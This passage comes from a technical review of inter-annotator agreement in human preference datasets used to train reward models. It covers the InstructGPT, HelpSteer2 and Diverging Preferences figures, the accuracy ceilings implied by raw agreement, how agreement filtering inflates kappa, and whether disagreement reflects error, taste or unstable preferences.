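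Agreement also varied with the difficulty of the comparison. The researchers agreed about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same trained policy, at a setting that makes its output more varied. They agreed about 80% of the time when one summary came from a baseline model and the other from a person. After they discussed comparisons, agreement reached about 95%, but their judgments were no longer independent.

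Labelers showed a similar pattern. They agreed with each other on 70.8% of comparisons when both summaries came from a model trained only on human-written examples, and on 60.4% when both came from a model of the same size trained with human feedback. The second figure has a standard error of almost 6 points, so the size of the drop is uncertain. If the drop is real, agreement measured early in a project will overstate agreement on the improved model's responses.

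*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, reports that the labelers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a separate group who produced none of that data agreed 77.3% of the time. The second group's higher agreement is surprising because only the first group had passed a screening test, though the test was meant partly to find people who were sensitive to different groups' preferences and good at spotting harmful output, not only to raise agreement. Both figures have standard errors of about 1.5 points or less, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the two groups may have judged comparisons of different difficulty.

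Bai and colleagues reported a lower figure of about 63%, which they called poor. It measures agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers, so it can't be compared directly with agreement among InstructGPT's labelers. The team chose its crowdworkers mainly for the quality and variety of their conversations and did not screen them for agreement.

There are other reasons to be careful with this figure. It is based on about 320 comparisons, which the team suspected were unusually hard because the reward model's accuracy was several points lower on them than on the full test set. The crowdworkers had also taken part in the conversations, so they may have known what kind of answer they wanted better than the researchers, who only read the conversations afterward. On the other hand, excluding weak preferences should have made agreement easier.

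More recent figures for choosing between two responses fall in the same range. *HREF* reports average leave-one-out agreement, which compares one annotator's verdict with those of the others, of 67.0%, with a range of 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 task categories. Leave-one-out agreement is usually higher than agreement between two individuals if the other verdicts are combined into a majority. For example, if each annotator has an 80% chance of picking the more popular response, two annotators agree 68% of the time, but one annotator agrees with the majority of three others 74% of the time.

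For *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, student annotators agreed on 70% of judgments about helpfulness and 86% of judgments about harmlessness. Before deciding, they read a list of features that a good response to the prompt might need, some of them written by the language model Claude 3 Opus, and picked the five most important. This guidance may have raised agreement by focusing annotators on the same features. But they had similar guidance for both tasks, so the gap suggests that people agree more easily on which response is less harmful than on which is more helpful.

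### Agreement on graded verdicts and ratings

*Diverging Preferences* reports a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref's five-grade verdicts and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, including the pairs that NVIDIA's team had removed. HelpSteer2 has separate scores for each response, so the researchers converted them to the same five grades by taking the difference between each person's scores for the two responses. They counted a difference of one point as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one.

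These are two of the easier figures to compare, but the datasets still differ in who judged the responses and which models wrote them. The number of judgments could also matter. The five judgments on a contested HelpSteer2 response form ten pairs, while the usual three judgments form three pairs. If every pair counts equally, the contested responses have extra influence and lower kappa.

The same study counts comparisons on which annotators preferred different responses, excluding those where every annotator had only a slight preference or none. Such disagreements made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. This share tends to rise with the number of raters per comparison (k), because each additional rater may disagree with the others. If every rater has an 80% chance of picking the more popular response, raters disagree on 32% of comparisons with two raters, 48% with three and 59% with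 four.

A kappa for ratings measures something slightly different from a kappa for preferences. Wang and colleagues' initial figure of 0.465 for helpfulness measures whether two people give the same response similar scores. A strict rater and a generous one may disagree about the scores of both responses in a pair and still prefer the same one.

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026), a study of how to use reward models to select training data, estimated the reliability of HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings. Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the responses rather than from differences between raters or random error. Comparing one annotator with the others gave a single-rater reliability of 0.62. A second estimate, based on all the raters, was 0.48, close to the initial kappa.

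Averaging could explain part of the gap between the two estimates. An average of several ratings is less noisy than one rating, so a single rater will correlate more strongly with an average than with another individual. If any two raters correlate at 0.48, one rater should correlate at about 0.56 with the average of two others.

The choice between the estimates affects how much extra ratings seem to help. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of k ratings from the reliability r of one:

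R_k = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r).

At the lower estimate, r = 0.48, averaging three ratings gives a reliability of 0.73, and averaging five gives 0.82. At the higher estimate, r = 0.62, averaging three gives 0.83, about the same as averaging five at the lower estimate.

The highest published agreement figures, including a weighted kappa above 0.8 for every part of Wang and colleagues' HelpSteer3-Preference, were calculated after filtering that kept only the most similar judgments. The table contains only figures from before any such filtering.

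| Source | Who or what is compared | Type of verdict | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Authors with each other | Best of four | About 60% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Labelers with each other | Two-way | 72% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Most common verdict of three labelers with researchers | Two-way | 77% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with each other, by difficulty | Two-way | About 65% to 80% |
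| InstructGPT | Labelers who produced the training data | Rankings | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT | Labelers who produced none of it | Rankings | 77.3% |
| Bai and colleagues | Researchers with crowdworkers | Two-way, weakest preferences removed | About 63% |
| *HREF* | One annotator with the others | Choice between two responses | 67.0% |
| *RMB* | Student annotators | Choice between two responses | 70% helpfulness, 86% harmlessness |
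| *Diverging Preferences*, MultiPref | Annotators with each other | Five grades, including a tie | Weighted kappa 0.268 |
| *Diverging Preferences*, HelpSteer2 | Annotators with each other | Five grades derived from scores | Weighted kappa 0.389 |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | Annotators with each other, first round | Helpfulness from 0 to 4 | Weighted kappa 0.465 |
| Modrzejewski and Radzikowski | One annotator with the others | Helpfulness from 0 to 4 | Reliability 0.62 |

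### Why raw agreement is not the ceiling on accuracy

A reward model's accuracy can exceed the raw agreement rate between raters, because each rater's verdict is partly a matter of chance. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and its reward models predicted the choices of labelers in their training data with 72.4% accuracy. The similarity of these figures does not show that the models had almost nothing left to learn.

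Suppose that on every comparison, each rater independently picks the more popular response with probability p. Two raters agree if both pick the popular response, which has probability p², or if both pick the other one, which has probability (1 − p)². Their expected agreement is therefore

a = p² + (1 − p)².

A perfect predictor always picks the more popular response, so it matches a single rater with probability p. At p = 0.8, two raters agree 68% of the time, but the perfect predictor matches a single rater 80% of the time. The gap is largest at p = 0.75, where raters agree 62.5% of the time and the predictor's accuracy is 75%.

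In this simple case, the ceiling follows directly from the agreement rate:

ceiling = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

For InstructGPT's 72.6%, the formula gives a ceiling of 83.6%, which would leave the reward models about 11 points short.

In real datasets, however, p varies between comparisons. The two examples with 22 votes in Gooding and Mansoor's paper, one evenly split and the other unanimous, are the extreme cases. When p varies, datasets with the same raw agreement can have different ceilings, as these three hypothetical datasets show.

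| Share of raters who prefer the more popular response | Raw agreement | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80% on every comparison | 68% | 80% |
| 90% on half the comparisons, 64% on the other half | 68% | 77% |
| 100% on 36% of comparisons, 50% on the rest | 68% | 68% |

This is because agreement and accuracy depend on p in different ways. Let d be the distance between p and one half. Raw agreement is ½ plus twice the average of d², while the accuracy ceiling is ½ plus the average of d. Squaring gives extra weight to comparisons on which people are nearly unanimous. A dataset with a few very clear comparisons and many even splits can therefore have the same raw agreement as one with a moderate majority on every comparison, but a lower ceiling.

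The ceiling is at least the raw agreement, because d is at most one half and so 2d² is at most d. It is at most the value that the formula gives for a constant p, because the average of the squares is at least the square of the average. It equals raw agreement only if every comparison is either unanimous or evenly split. For InstructGPT, the ceiling lies somewhere between 72.6% and 83.6%, so the agreement rate isn't enough to determine whether the reward models were close to the ceiling or well below it.

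Data from Stiennon and colleagues narrows the range for the ceiling. Two labelers agreed on 68.6% of comparisons between summaries from one baseline model, which puts the ceiling between 68.6% and 80.5%. A combined verdict from at least three other labelers matched a labeler 74.4% of the time. No predictor can beat the ceiling, so it is probably at least about 74%. The largest reward model in this test matched labelers 70.8% of the time, slightly more often than another labeler did but less often than the combined verdict did. Each of these agreement rates has a standard error of about 2 points, and they may not rest on exactly the same comparisons, so their order is more informative than the exact gaps between them.

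Agreement with the researchers followed a similar order: 77.7% for single labelers, 78.0% for the reward model, and 84.4% for the group of labelers. Bai and colleagues likewise found that their largest reward model agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although it was trained on crowdworkers' judgments. A model can do this because it learns from many people's choices on similar comparisons, so some of their errors and quirks cancel out.

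This calculation assumes that the raters are drawn at random from one population and that the model isn't given the identity of the rater behind each verdict. If raters have stable individual tastes, a model given the rater's identity could exceed the ceiling by predicting that person's choice instead of the most popular one.

Raw agreement determines the best possible Brier score, the measure of probability error from the first section. If a share p of raters prefers one of two responses, the lowest expected Brier score on that comparison is p(1 − p), and the chance that two raters disagree is 2p(1 − p). Averaged over any mix of comparisons, the best Brier score is therefore half the rate of disagreement. It is 0.16 at 68% agreement and about 0.137 at InstructGPT's 72.6%.

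Two judgments per comparison on a random sample are enough to estimate the best possible Brier score. The accuracy ceiling also depends on how the split of opinion varies across comparisons, so estimating it requires more than two judgments on at least some of them.

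## Effects of discarding dissenting judgments and contested comparisons

Wang and colleagues raised weighted kappa in HelpSteer2-Preference from 0.489 for the raw judgments to 0.878 for the final dataset by discarding judgments and comparisons that showed disagreement. Filtering of this kind raises agreement even among random judgments, so the increase alone does not show that the dataset improved. That requires other evidence, such as the accuracy of reward models trained with and without the filtering.

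### The HelpSteer2-Preference procedure

The three to five verdicts on each comparison ran from −3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better), with no zero. The team processed them in four steps:

1. Keep the three most similar judgments and discard any others.
2. Drop the comparison if the highest and lowest of the three are more than 2 points apart. This removed 10% of comparisons.
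3. Average the three judgments and round to the nearest whole number.
4. Drop the comparison if the result is zero. This removed 22% of the comparisons that were left.

The first two examples below come from the paper, and the third is hypothetical.

| Judgments | Three most similar | Spread | Rounded average | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3, −1, 2, 3 | −1, 2, 3 | 4 | 1 | Dropped for its spread |
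| −1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | 2 | 0 | Dropped as zero |
| −3, −2, 1, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 2 | 1 | 2 | Kept: response 2 is better |

In the third example, two of five annotators clearly preferred response 1, but the final dataset has no trace of their verdicts.

Weighted kappa was 0.843 after the team selected the three judgments and applied the spread limit, and it rose to 0.878 after the team dropped the zeros. The two filters together removed about 30% of comparisons.

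In every comparison that survives both filters, all the retained judgments favor the same response. Annotators could not choose zero, so a judgment for response 1 and a judgment for response 2 are always at least 2 points apart. Three judgments that include both sides can therefore pass the spread limit only if each is −1 or 1. Their average then rounds to zero, and the comparison is removed.

### Why selection raises agreement by construction

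If five raters each flipped a fair coin instead of reading the responses, at least three of their verdicts would always match. Keeping the three most similar verdicts on each comparison would therefore give 100% agreement and a kappa of 1, although the original verdicts would have 50% agreement and a kappa of 0. At least three verdicts would match 62.5% of the time with four raters and 25% of the time with three.

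Much of this also applies to the scale from −3 to 3. Each judgment favors one response or the other, so at least three out of five favor the same one. Those three can't be more than 2 points apart, so the spread limit never removes a comparison with five judgments, even if they are random. It has more effect with fewer raters, removing 72% of comparisons if three raters choose at random among the six grades.

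The random judgments that survive look very reliable. After both filters, the three judgments on a comparison are all between 1 and 3 or all between −3 and −1, and two of them differ by 1.33 on average when squared. Two judgments taken from different comparisons have an average squared difference of 9.33, because half the time they are on opposite sides. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 1.33 / 9.33, or 0.86. Before the zeros are removed, it is 0.83. These figures are very close to the 0.878 and 0.843 that Wang and colleagues report. (They depend on how often raters use each grade, and on treating −1 and 1 as two points apart. If −1 and 1 count as neighboring grades, the results for random judgments are 0.77 and 0.76.)

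NVIDIA's annotators were clearly not guessing, since their kappa was 0.489 before any filtering and the spread limit removed only 10% of their comparisons. The kappa of 0.878 after filtering does not show this, because filtering could produce the same value from random judgments. A better test of the filtered labels would set aside one judgment per comparison before the selection and then check how often the label predicts it.

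### Separating better annotation from selection

The original HelpSteer2 ratings also became more consistent during the project, partly because the annotation improved. Weighted kappa for helpfulness was 0.465 in the initial collection, 0.706 after a set of improvements and 0.791 after a final filter. Wang and colleagues report that about half of all annotations were excluded during this process.

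The rise in kappa to 0.706 has several causes that the published figures don't separate. The team clarified its guidelines for unusual cases, such as prompts with unclear instructions, which can make judgments more consistent. Scale AI removed annotations by people it considered untrustworthy or who consistently disagreed with others. This may help too, since someone who is careless on one task may be careless on others. The team also kept only the three annotations that agreed most for each response, which raises kappa whether or not the discarded annotations were mistakes.

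HelpSteer2 added two annotators when the first three differed by more than 2 points, which made it especially easy to select ratings that agreed. On a scale from 0 to 4, any five usable ratings include three that meet the team's standard of being within 2 points of each other, because the middle rating can't be more than 2 points from both the lowest and the highest. The final filter still removed about 10% of samples for differences above 2 points, perhaps because earlier checks had eliminated some of their ratings.

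The figures for the other attributes help show what each stage did. The final filter used only helpfulness, so attributes less related to helpfulness should have gained less from it.

| Attribute | Initial kappa | After improvements | After final filter | Gain from final filter | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 0.085 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 0.078 | 0.94 |
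| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.041 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0.011 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.012 | 0.06 |

The gains follow this pattern, as we would expect if the final filter mainly selected for agreement on helpfulness. The earlier improvements don't seem to follow it, since they raised kappa for verbosity by 0.194 even though verbosity is almost unrelated to helpfulness. If the team chose the three closest annotations by their helpfulness scores, most of that gain probably came from better guidelines and the removal of unreliable annotators. But the paper doesn't specify whether "most in agreement" refers to helpfulness or to all five ratings, so this is only suggestive.

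Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference, which they credit to strict recruitment, quality control and filtering together. They give no kappa from before the filtering, so the contribution of each is unknown. They kept the three most similar judgments and applied the same spread limit, but used a stricter rejection rule that removed a comparison if even one annotator found both responses invalid.

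They compare this 0.890 with 0.878 for HelpSteer2-Preference, but the two figures cover different sets of comparisons. The new figure includes comparisons with an average of zero, which the team released but didn't use to train reward models. The HelpSteer2-Preference paper reports 0.878 without those comparisons and 0.843 with them.

### Whether filtering improved NVIDIA's reward models

Wang and colleagues tested their filtering by training reward models on differently processed versions of HelpSteer2-Preference. Each model started from a version of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that the team had already trained to predict helpfulness ratings. The table shows their accuracy on RewardBench, a test set with one correct answer per comparison.

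| Training data | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full filtering | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
| No spread limit | 92.7 | 97.8 | 84.2 | 94.2 | 94.6 |
| No spread limit, all judgments averaged | 92.3 | 98.6 | 82.2 | 93.2 | 95.0 |

The last row, where the team averaged all the judgments, is the only evidence on discarding dissenting judgments. That model scored 0.4 points lower than the one in the row above, which also had no spread limit but used only the three most similar judgments. Averaging all the judgments can change which response counts as preferred or bring the average to zero. It also changes a comparison's weight in training, because the team multiplied the loss by the strength of the preference, from 1 to 3. The two models also used different learning rates, each chosen from three options. No version averaged all the judgments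 while keeping the spread limit, and none kept the comparisons with an average of zero.

A difference of 0.4 points is too small to distinguish from chance. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) has 358 Chat items, 456 Chat Hard items, 740 Safety items and 1,431 Reasoning items. Wang and colleagues' overall score is the plain average of the four categories, so Chat Hard counts for a quarter of the score with only 15% of the items. At these accuracies, the standard error is about 0.54 points for one overall score and about 0.77 points for the difference between two models if their mistakes are unrelated. Models with similar training tend to fail on the same items, which makes the comparison more precise. But even if the two models shared 80% of their mistakes, the standard error would be about 0.37 points, nearly as large as the 0.4-point difference.

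These calculations account only for variation from the choice of test items. Training the same model again would also change the score slightly. When Wang and colleagues removed 42 prompts that might overlap with RewardBench, less than half a percent of the total, the score fell from 93.7 to 93.3. They considered this drop negligible, but it is as large as the apparent benefit of discarding dissenting judgments. They also evaluated up to four checkpoints per training run and reported only the highest RewardBench score.

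The evidence for the full procedure is stronger. Removing both the spread limit and the selection of three judgments lowered the RewardBench score by 1.4 points. That drop is almost twice the standard error if the models' mistakes are unrelated, and a larger multiple if they share many mistakes. The unfiltered version also had more training comparisons, so a shortage of data can't explain its lower score. Still, RewardBench doesn't measure how well a model predicts the way people divide on contested comparisons, so filtering may have made those predictions worse.

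### Training sets chosen by their level of agreement

Gooding and Mansoor held the size of the training set constant and varied only which comparisons it contained. From the comparisons with repeated judgments in Stiennon and colleagues' data, they built four training sets of 2,000 each:

- MAX had the highest agreement, with preference for comparisons judged many times.
- MIN had the lowest agreement, again with preference for comparisons judged many times.
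- DIST had a balanced mix that followed the range of agreement in the original data.
- RAND was a random sample.

They trained a reward model with 13 billion parameters on each set and tested it on 1,267 other randomly chosen comparisons. The model trained on DIST learned fastest and reached the highest accuracy, while the one trained on MIN was clearly worst. At an accuracy of around 70%, the standard error on a test set of this size is about 1.3 points. Small gaps between MAX, DIST and RAND could therefore be due to chance, but the authors describe the gap between MIN and the others as distinct.

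They also compared the models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries from SummEval, an existing dataset. The table gives the rank correlation for the most accurate version of each model, where 1 would mean that the model's order matched the experts' order.

| Training set | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAX | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
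| DIST | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| RAND | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| MIN | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

The model trained on MAX was best at consistency, or how well a summary matches the facts of its source. The model trained on DIST was best at coherence and relevance, on which experts and non-experts often disagree. The model trained on the random sample had the best average across the four qualities.

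Finally, Gooding and Mansoor used each reward model to train a small summarization model and measured how closely its summaries matched human-written ones. DIST gave the best results before the model began to overfit, and MIN the worst. MAX produced no improvement on two of the three measures, despite its good accuracy as a reward model. They suspect that reward models can learn superficial signs of quality from comparisons with high agreement, because people agree most easily when one summary is obviously worse.

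This experiment is good evidence against training only on contested comparisons, but weaker evidence that a carefully balanced mix is better than a random one. The authors acknowledge that RAND and DIST had similar distributions of agreement, since relatively few comparisons had repeated judgments. The experiment also doesn't contradict NVIDIA's results. NVIDIA removed the most contested 30% of its comparisons and kept many slight preferences, so its filtered dataset was much less extreme than MAX.

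### Later tests of agreement filtering

In *RA-DPO*, Wang, Raeissi and colleagues (2026) at Utrecht University tested agreement filtering by training language models to decide whether social media posts, each with six human labels, were sexist. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The preferred answer was the majority label, and the rejected answer was its opposite.

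Selecting posts by label agreement allowed a smaller training set, but random samples of the same size did about as well. GPT-4o trained on 1,661 posts with unanimous labels had an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of 0.821, the same as when it was trained on all 5,536 posts. With half the data, the score was 0.819 for posts selected mainly by agreement and 0.814 for random ones. None of the five such comparisons, across two datasets and three models, showed a significant difference. The training set could be smaller because the task needed fewer examples, not because of which examples were chosen.

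With only 554 posts, restricting the data to unanimous labels could lower a model's score. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 0.512 with unanimous posts and 0.543 with random ones, while a Qwen model of the same size scored about the same with both. Llama's disadvantage disappeared when the selection preserved the original mix of agreement levels.

Training only on evenly split posts gave results similar to MIN, at least for the largest model. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.724 to 0.653 after training on 665 posts with three votes on each side. An even split has no majority, so either label conflicts with half the raters. The two smaller models' scores stayed at or slightly above their starting level.

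Research on training with ties is also relevant to NVIDIA's decision to drop comparisons with an average of zero. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained two small reward models on 32,768 comparisons and varied the share of ties, training the models to predict a 50% preference probability for each tie. The preferences were simulated, with labels from an existing reward model. Accuracy on comparisons similar to the training data was 92.2% with no ties and 93.4% with half the comparisons tied for a Llama model, and 93.6% and 95.3% for a Gemma model. On RewardBench, ties gave no consistent benefit. Training only on ties failed completely, since a model can fit them by giving every response the same score.

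Leaving out ties affected the models' predicted probabilities much more than their accuracy. The researchers measured log loss against the simulated preference probabilities. Without ties in training, the losses were 1.04 for Llama and 6.48 for Gemma, both worse than the 0.69 from predicting 50% every time. Training with a quarter of ties reduced them to 0.33 and 0.60. Losses as high as those without ties require confident predictions that are often wrong or far too strong. This suggests that a reward model trained without close comparisons can become badly overconfident, even if its accuracy hardly suffers. However, including contested comparisons may not be enough to prevent this with human data. *Diverging Preferences* found that reward models gave contested comparisons score differences similar to those for high-agreement comparisons, even when the training data included every annotator's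 label.

Some developers filter by agreement with reward models instead of agreement among raters. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a filter that keeps a label if two reward models agree with it and reverses the label if they don't. When people checked the results, they agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversed ones. When a single older reward model did the filtering, the corresponding figures were 69% and 57% for one model and 72% and 61% for another. This check uses judgments that played no part in the selection, unlike a kappa calculated after filtering.

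Another approach is to filter out unreliable raters and keep the contested comparisons. *Users as Annotators* (2025) estimated how attentive each user was and trained only on data from the top 80%. This raised the average reward of the resulting language model's responses by more than 10% and its win rate against the original model by about 5%, despite the smaller dataset. But the users were simulated, with a reward model as the fully attentive user and less attentive versions of it as the others, so departures from its preferences were errors by design. Human raters can also disagree because they want different things, so a filter that removes dissenters would remove real preferences along with the mistakes.

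## Whether disagreement is error, taste or an unstable preference

A rater who disagrees with the majority may have made a mistake or may want something different. The rater's preference may also be unstable, so that the same person would have agreed with the majority on another day. One judgment per rater can't distinguish these explanations, no matter how many raters there are.

### What extra judgments can reveal

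Suppose 75% of the judgments on a comparison favor response A. The table gives three hypothetical explanations.

| Why judgments differ | Two raters agree | One rater gives the same answer twice |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A, but a quarter of judgments are slips | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 75% of people always prefer A, and 25% always prefer B | 62.5% | 100% |
| Everyone's preference fluctuates and favors A 75% of the time | 62.5% | 62.5% |

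With enough raters, the vote share would be 75% in all three cases, but it would mean different things. If the dissenting judgments are mistakes, the majority label is right and the vote share understates the case for A. If people have lasting differences, the vote share measures them, and reducing it to a majority label discards that information. If everyone's preference fluctuates, the vote share predicts how often people will choose A, but there is no distinct minority that a different response would satisfy.

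Asking the same people again separates lasting differences from the other two explanations. Let q be a person's probability of choosing A on a given occasion. Then

self-agreement − agreement between raters = 2 × Var(q),

where Var(q) is the variance of q across people. In the second row of the table, q is 1 for three-quarters of people and 0 for the rest. The variance is 0.1875, which gives the gap of 37.5 percentage points. In the other two rows everyone has the same q, so there is no gap.

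When a rater judges the same pair twice and gives different answers, the repeat alone can't show whether one answer was a mistake or the rater's preference is unstable. Telling these apart requires an outside check, such as whether one response contains a false claim. Averaging across raters removes mistakes only if raters make them independently. If most raters overlook the same false claim, extra judgments make the wrong label look more certain.

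A rater who consistently misunderstands the task in the same way will look like someone with a lasting taste. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give the example of "helpful" in *Position*, a critique of how developers interpret human feedback. One annotator may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Clearer instructions could reduce this kind of disagreement, whereas collecting more judgments would only measure it.

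### Ten causes of disagreement

*Diverging Preferences* is the most detailed attempt to explain why raters disagree about particular comparisons. It starts from the disagreements described earlier, which make up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. In 11% of all MultiPref comparisons and 15% of all HelpSteer2 comparisons, the disagreement was sharp, and each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

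The researchers developed a list of causes from 100 randomly chosen disagreements in each dataset. Three of them then coded 50 new disagreements from each dataset to test how consistently they assigned causes. They could assign more than one cause to each disagreement.

| Cause | What raters disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | Which valid reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
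| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Whether and how to use lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether a safety concern justifies refusing | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether the model should say it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
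| Comply or refuse | Whether to answer or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| Refuse or refuse | Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False claims or broken output in a response | 14% | 24% |

The percentages add up to about 160% in each dataset, so a typical disagreement had one or two causes. One prompt was a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the responses were 356 and 53 words long. Another was an instruction to act as a PostgreSQL database server. One response was a first-person description of the server, and the other was a command prompt ready for input.

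The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than annotators' mistakes, and that factors such as verbosity, complexity and unclear prompts influence more than 75% of them. The researchers agreed only moderately with each other when coding the causes. Cohen's kappa, which counted only identical sets of causes as agreement, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, which gave partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2.

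This makes the frequency of any one cause uncertain. With only 50 to 100 comparisons per dataset, the difference between 14% and 24% for errors could also be due to chance. But the broader conclusion would hold even if the coders missed half of the cases involving errors, since the true shares would then be 28% and 48%, still less than half.

A more serious problem is that the taxonomy has no category for rater mistakes, such as skimming the text or clicking the wrong button. Its "errors" category covers only errors in the responses. A rater who chose a response containing a false claim may have missed the claim, or may have noticed it and cared less about it. Coders trying to explain a disagreement will usually find a reason, since most pairs of responses differ in length or format. To show that these differences cause disagreement, the researchers would also need to code comparisons on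 which raters agreed.

Occasional slips could produce a similar amount of disagreement. If everyone preferred the same response but 10% of judgments were slips, four raters would disagree on 34% of comparisons and three raters on 27%. But slips at that rate would give a kappa of about 0.64 on two-way choices, far above MultiPref's weighted kappa of 0.268, so they can't explain all of the disagreement. The taxonomy shows that raters often had sensible reasons to disagree, but the claim that tastes cause most disagreement remains unproven.

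Agreement by topic gives some further evidence, since taste should matter less where raters can check the answer. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports written by language models. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.503 on law and regulation and 0.476 on science and technology, compared with 0.371 on daily life and 0.348 on the arts. This order fits the idea that taste causes disagreement. But the experts also often disagreed about law, either because they made mistakes or because legal reports vary in style too.

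Having to pick one response can also create disagreement between people who would accept both. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants whether each of three responses to a prompt was acceptable, with three participants per prompt. On 79% of the 107 prompts, a majority accepted at least two responses. The researchers give the example of Malaysia's independence date, which could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

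The study interprets the 79% of prompts with two or more majority-accepted responses as evidence of different but valid perspectives. However, participants accepted 65% of all responses, and random acceptance at that rate would produce a share of about 80%. The result shows that people often find several responses acceptable, but not that lasting cultural differences determine which ones they accept.

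### The same comparisons in two formats

If disagreement comes from lasting tastes, the same two people should disagree about the same comparisons each time they judge them. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) assigned each of 720 comparisons from Anthropic's dataset, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, to two of 33 students on a graduate computer science course. Each student judged their comparisons twice, once by rating each response separately from 1 to 5 and once by choosing the better response or neither and indicating how much better it was. The instructions deliberately left "quality" open to interpretation.

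The format made little difference to overall agreement. Two students gave the same verdict (A, B or neither) on 59% of comparisons when they chose directly and 54% when the researchers derived verdicts from the students' ratings. But the disagreements fell on largely different comparisons. The size of the disagreement in one format correlated at only 0.2 with its size in the other. The two sets of comparisons with large disagreements, one from each format, had an overlap score of 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets.

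Students also often disagreed with themselves. A student's verdicts in the two formats matched 60% of the time, hardly more often than two students' direct choices did. Complete reversals occurred 12% of the time within one student, compared with 19% between two students' direct choices and 14% between two students' ratings. Self-agreement and agreement between students differed by only 1 to 6 points, which suggests that lasting differences between students play a small role, unless the change of format made students look less consistent than they are.

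Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few comparisons are ambiguous under all conditions, and that the two formats may measure different things. But the students never repeated the same format, so some of the apparent effect of format may simply reflect students changing their minds. The correlation of 0.2 is also between disagreement about ratings and disagreement about preferences, and one can occur without the other, as the earlier example of a strict and a generous rater showed.

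With only two raters per comparison, the correlation could be low even if some comparisons were much more contested than others. Suppose people are evenly split on half the comparisons and unanimous on the rest, and each judgment is an independent draw from that split. The correlation between disagreement on the first and second occasions would then be only 0.33. The low correlation is therefore better evidence against stable individual tastes than against some comparisons being more contested than others.

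Combining both formats gave four labels per comparison but left overall agreement almost unchanged, with Krippendorff's alpha rising from 0.44 to 0.45. Comparisons with large disagreements still had no clear winner. Dsouza and Kovatchev also derived labels from language models of up to 8 billion parameters, using the probability each model assigned to the two responses. The comparisons that divided the models were mostly different from those that divided the students, with an overlap score below 0.07.

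### The same rater on another day

Asking the same people to repeat a comparison tests more directly whether their preferences are stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one of which drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% when they had originally called the response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

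If people pick their usual favorite with the same probability each time, self-agreement of 68% corresponds to a probability of 80%, so about one judgment in five would differ from the rater's own usual preference. This is a rough estimate from ten people, and the 68% has a standard error of at least 5 points. The researchers also counted a switch to "about the same" as inconsistent, so not every change was a reversal. Participants judged answers to their own queries, so there is no figure for agreement between raters to compare with the 68%.

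The researchers describe their reward model's 72.8% accuracy as close to the 73.9% repeat rate for strong preferences. But a model's accuracy can exceed the repeat rate, for the same reason that it can exceed the rate of agreement between raters. Under the same assumption of a constant probability, a model that always predicted each person's usual preference would be right about 85% of the time.

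People may be more stable on other tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they later re-rated some pairs with the responses in reverse order, every second rating was within one point of the first. But different annotators' ratings of overall similarity correlated at only 0.47. Together, these results suggest that people consistently differed in how they understood similarity, although a one-point tolerance is generous on a five-point scale.

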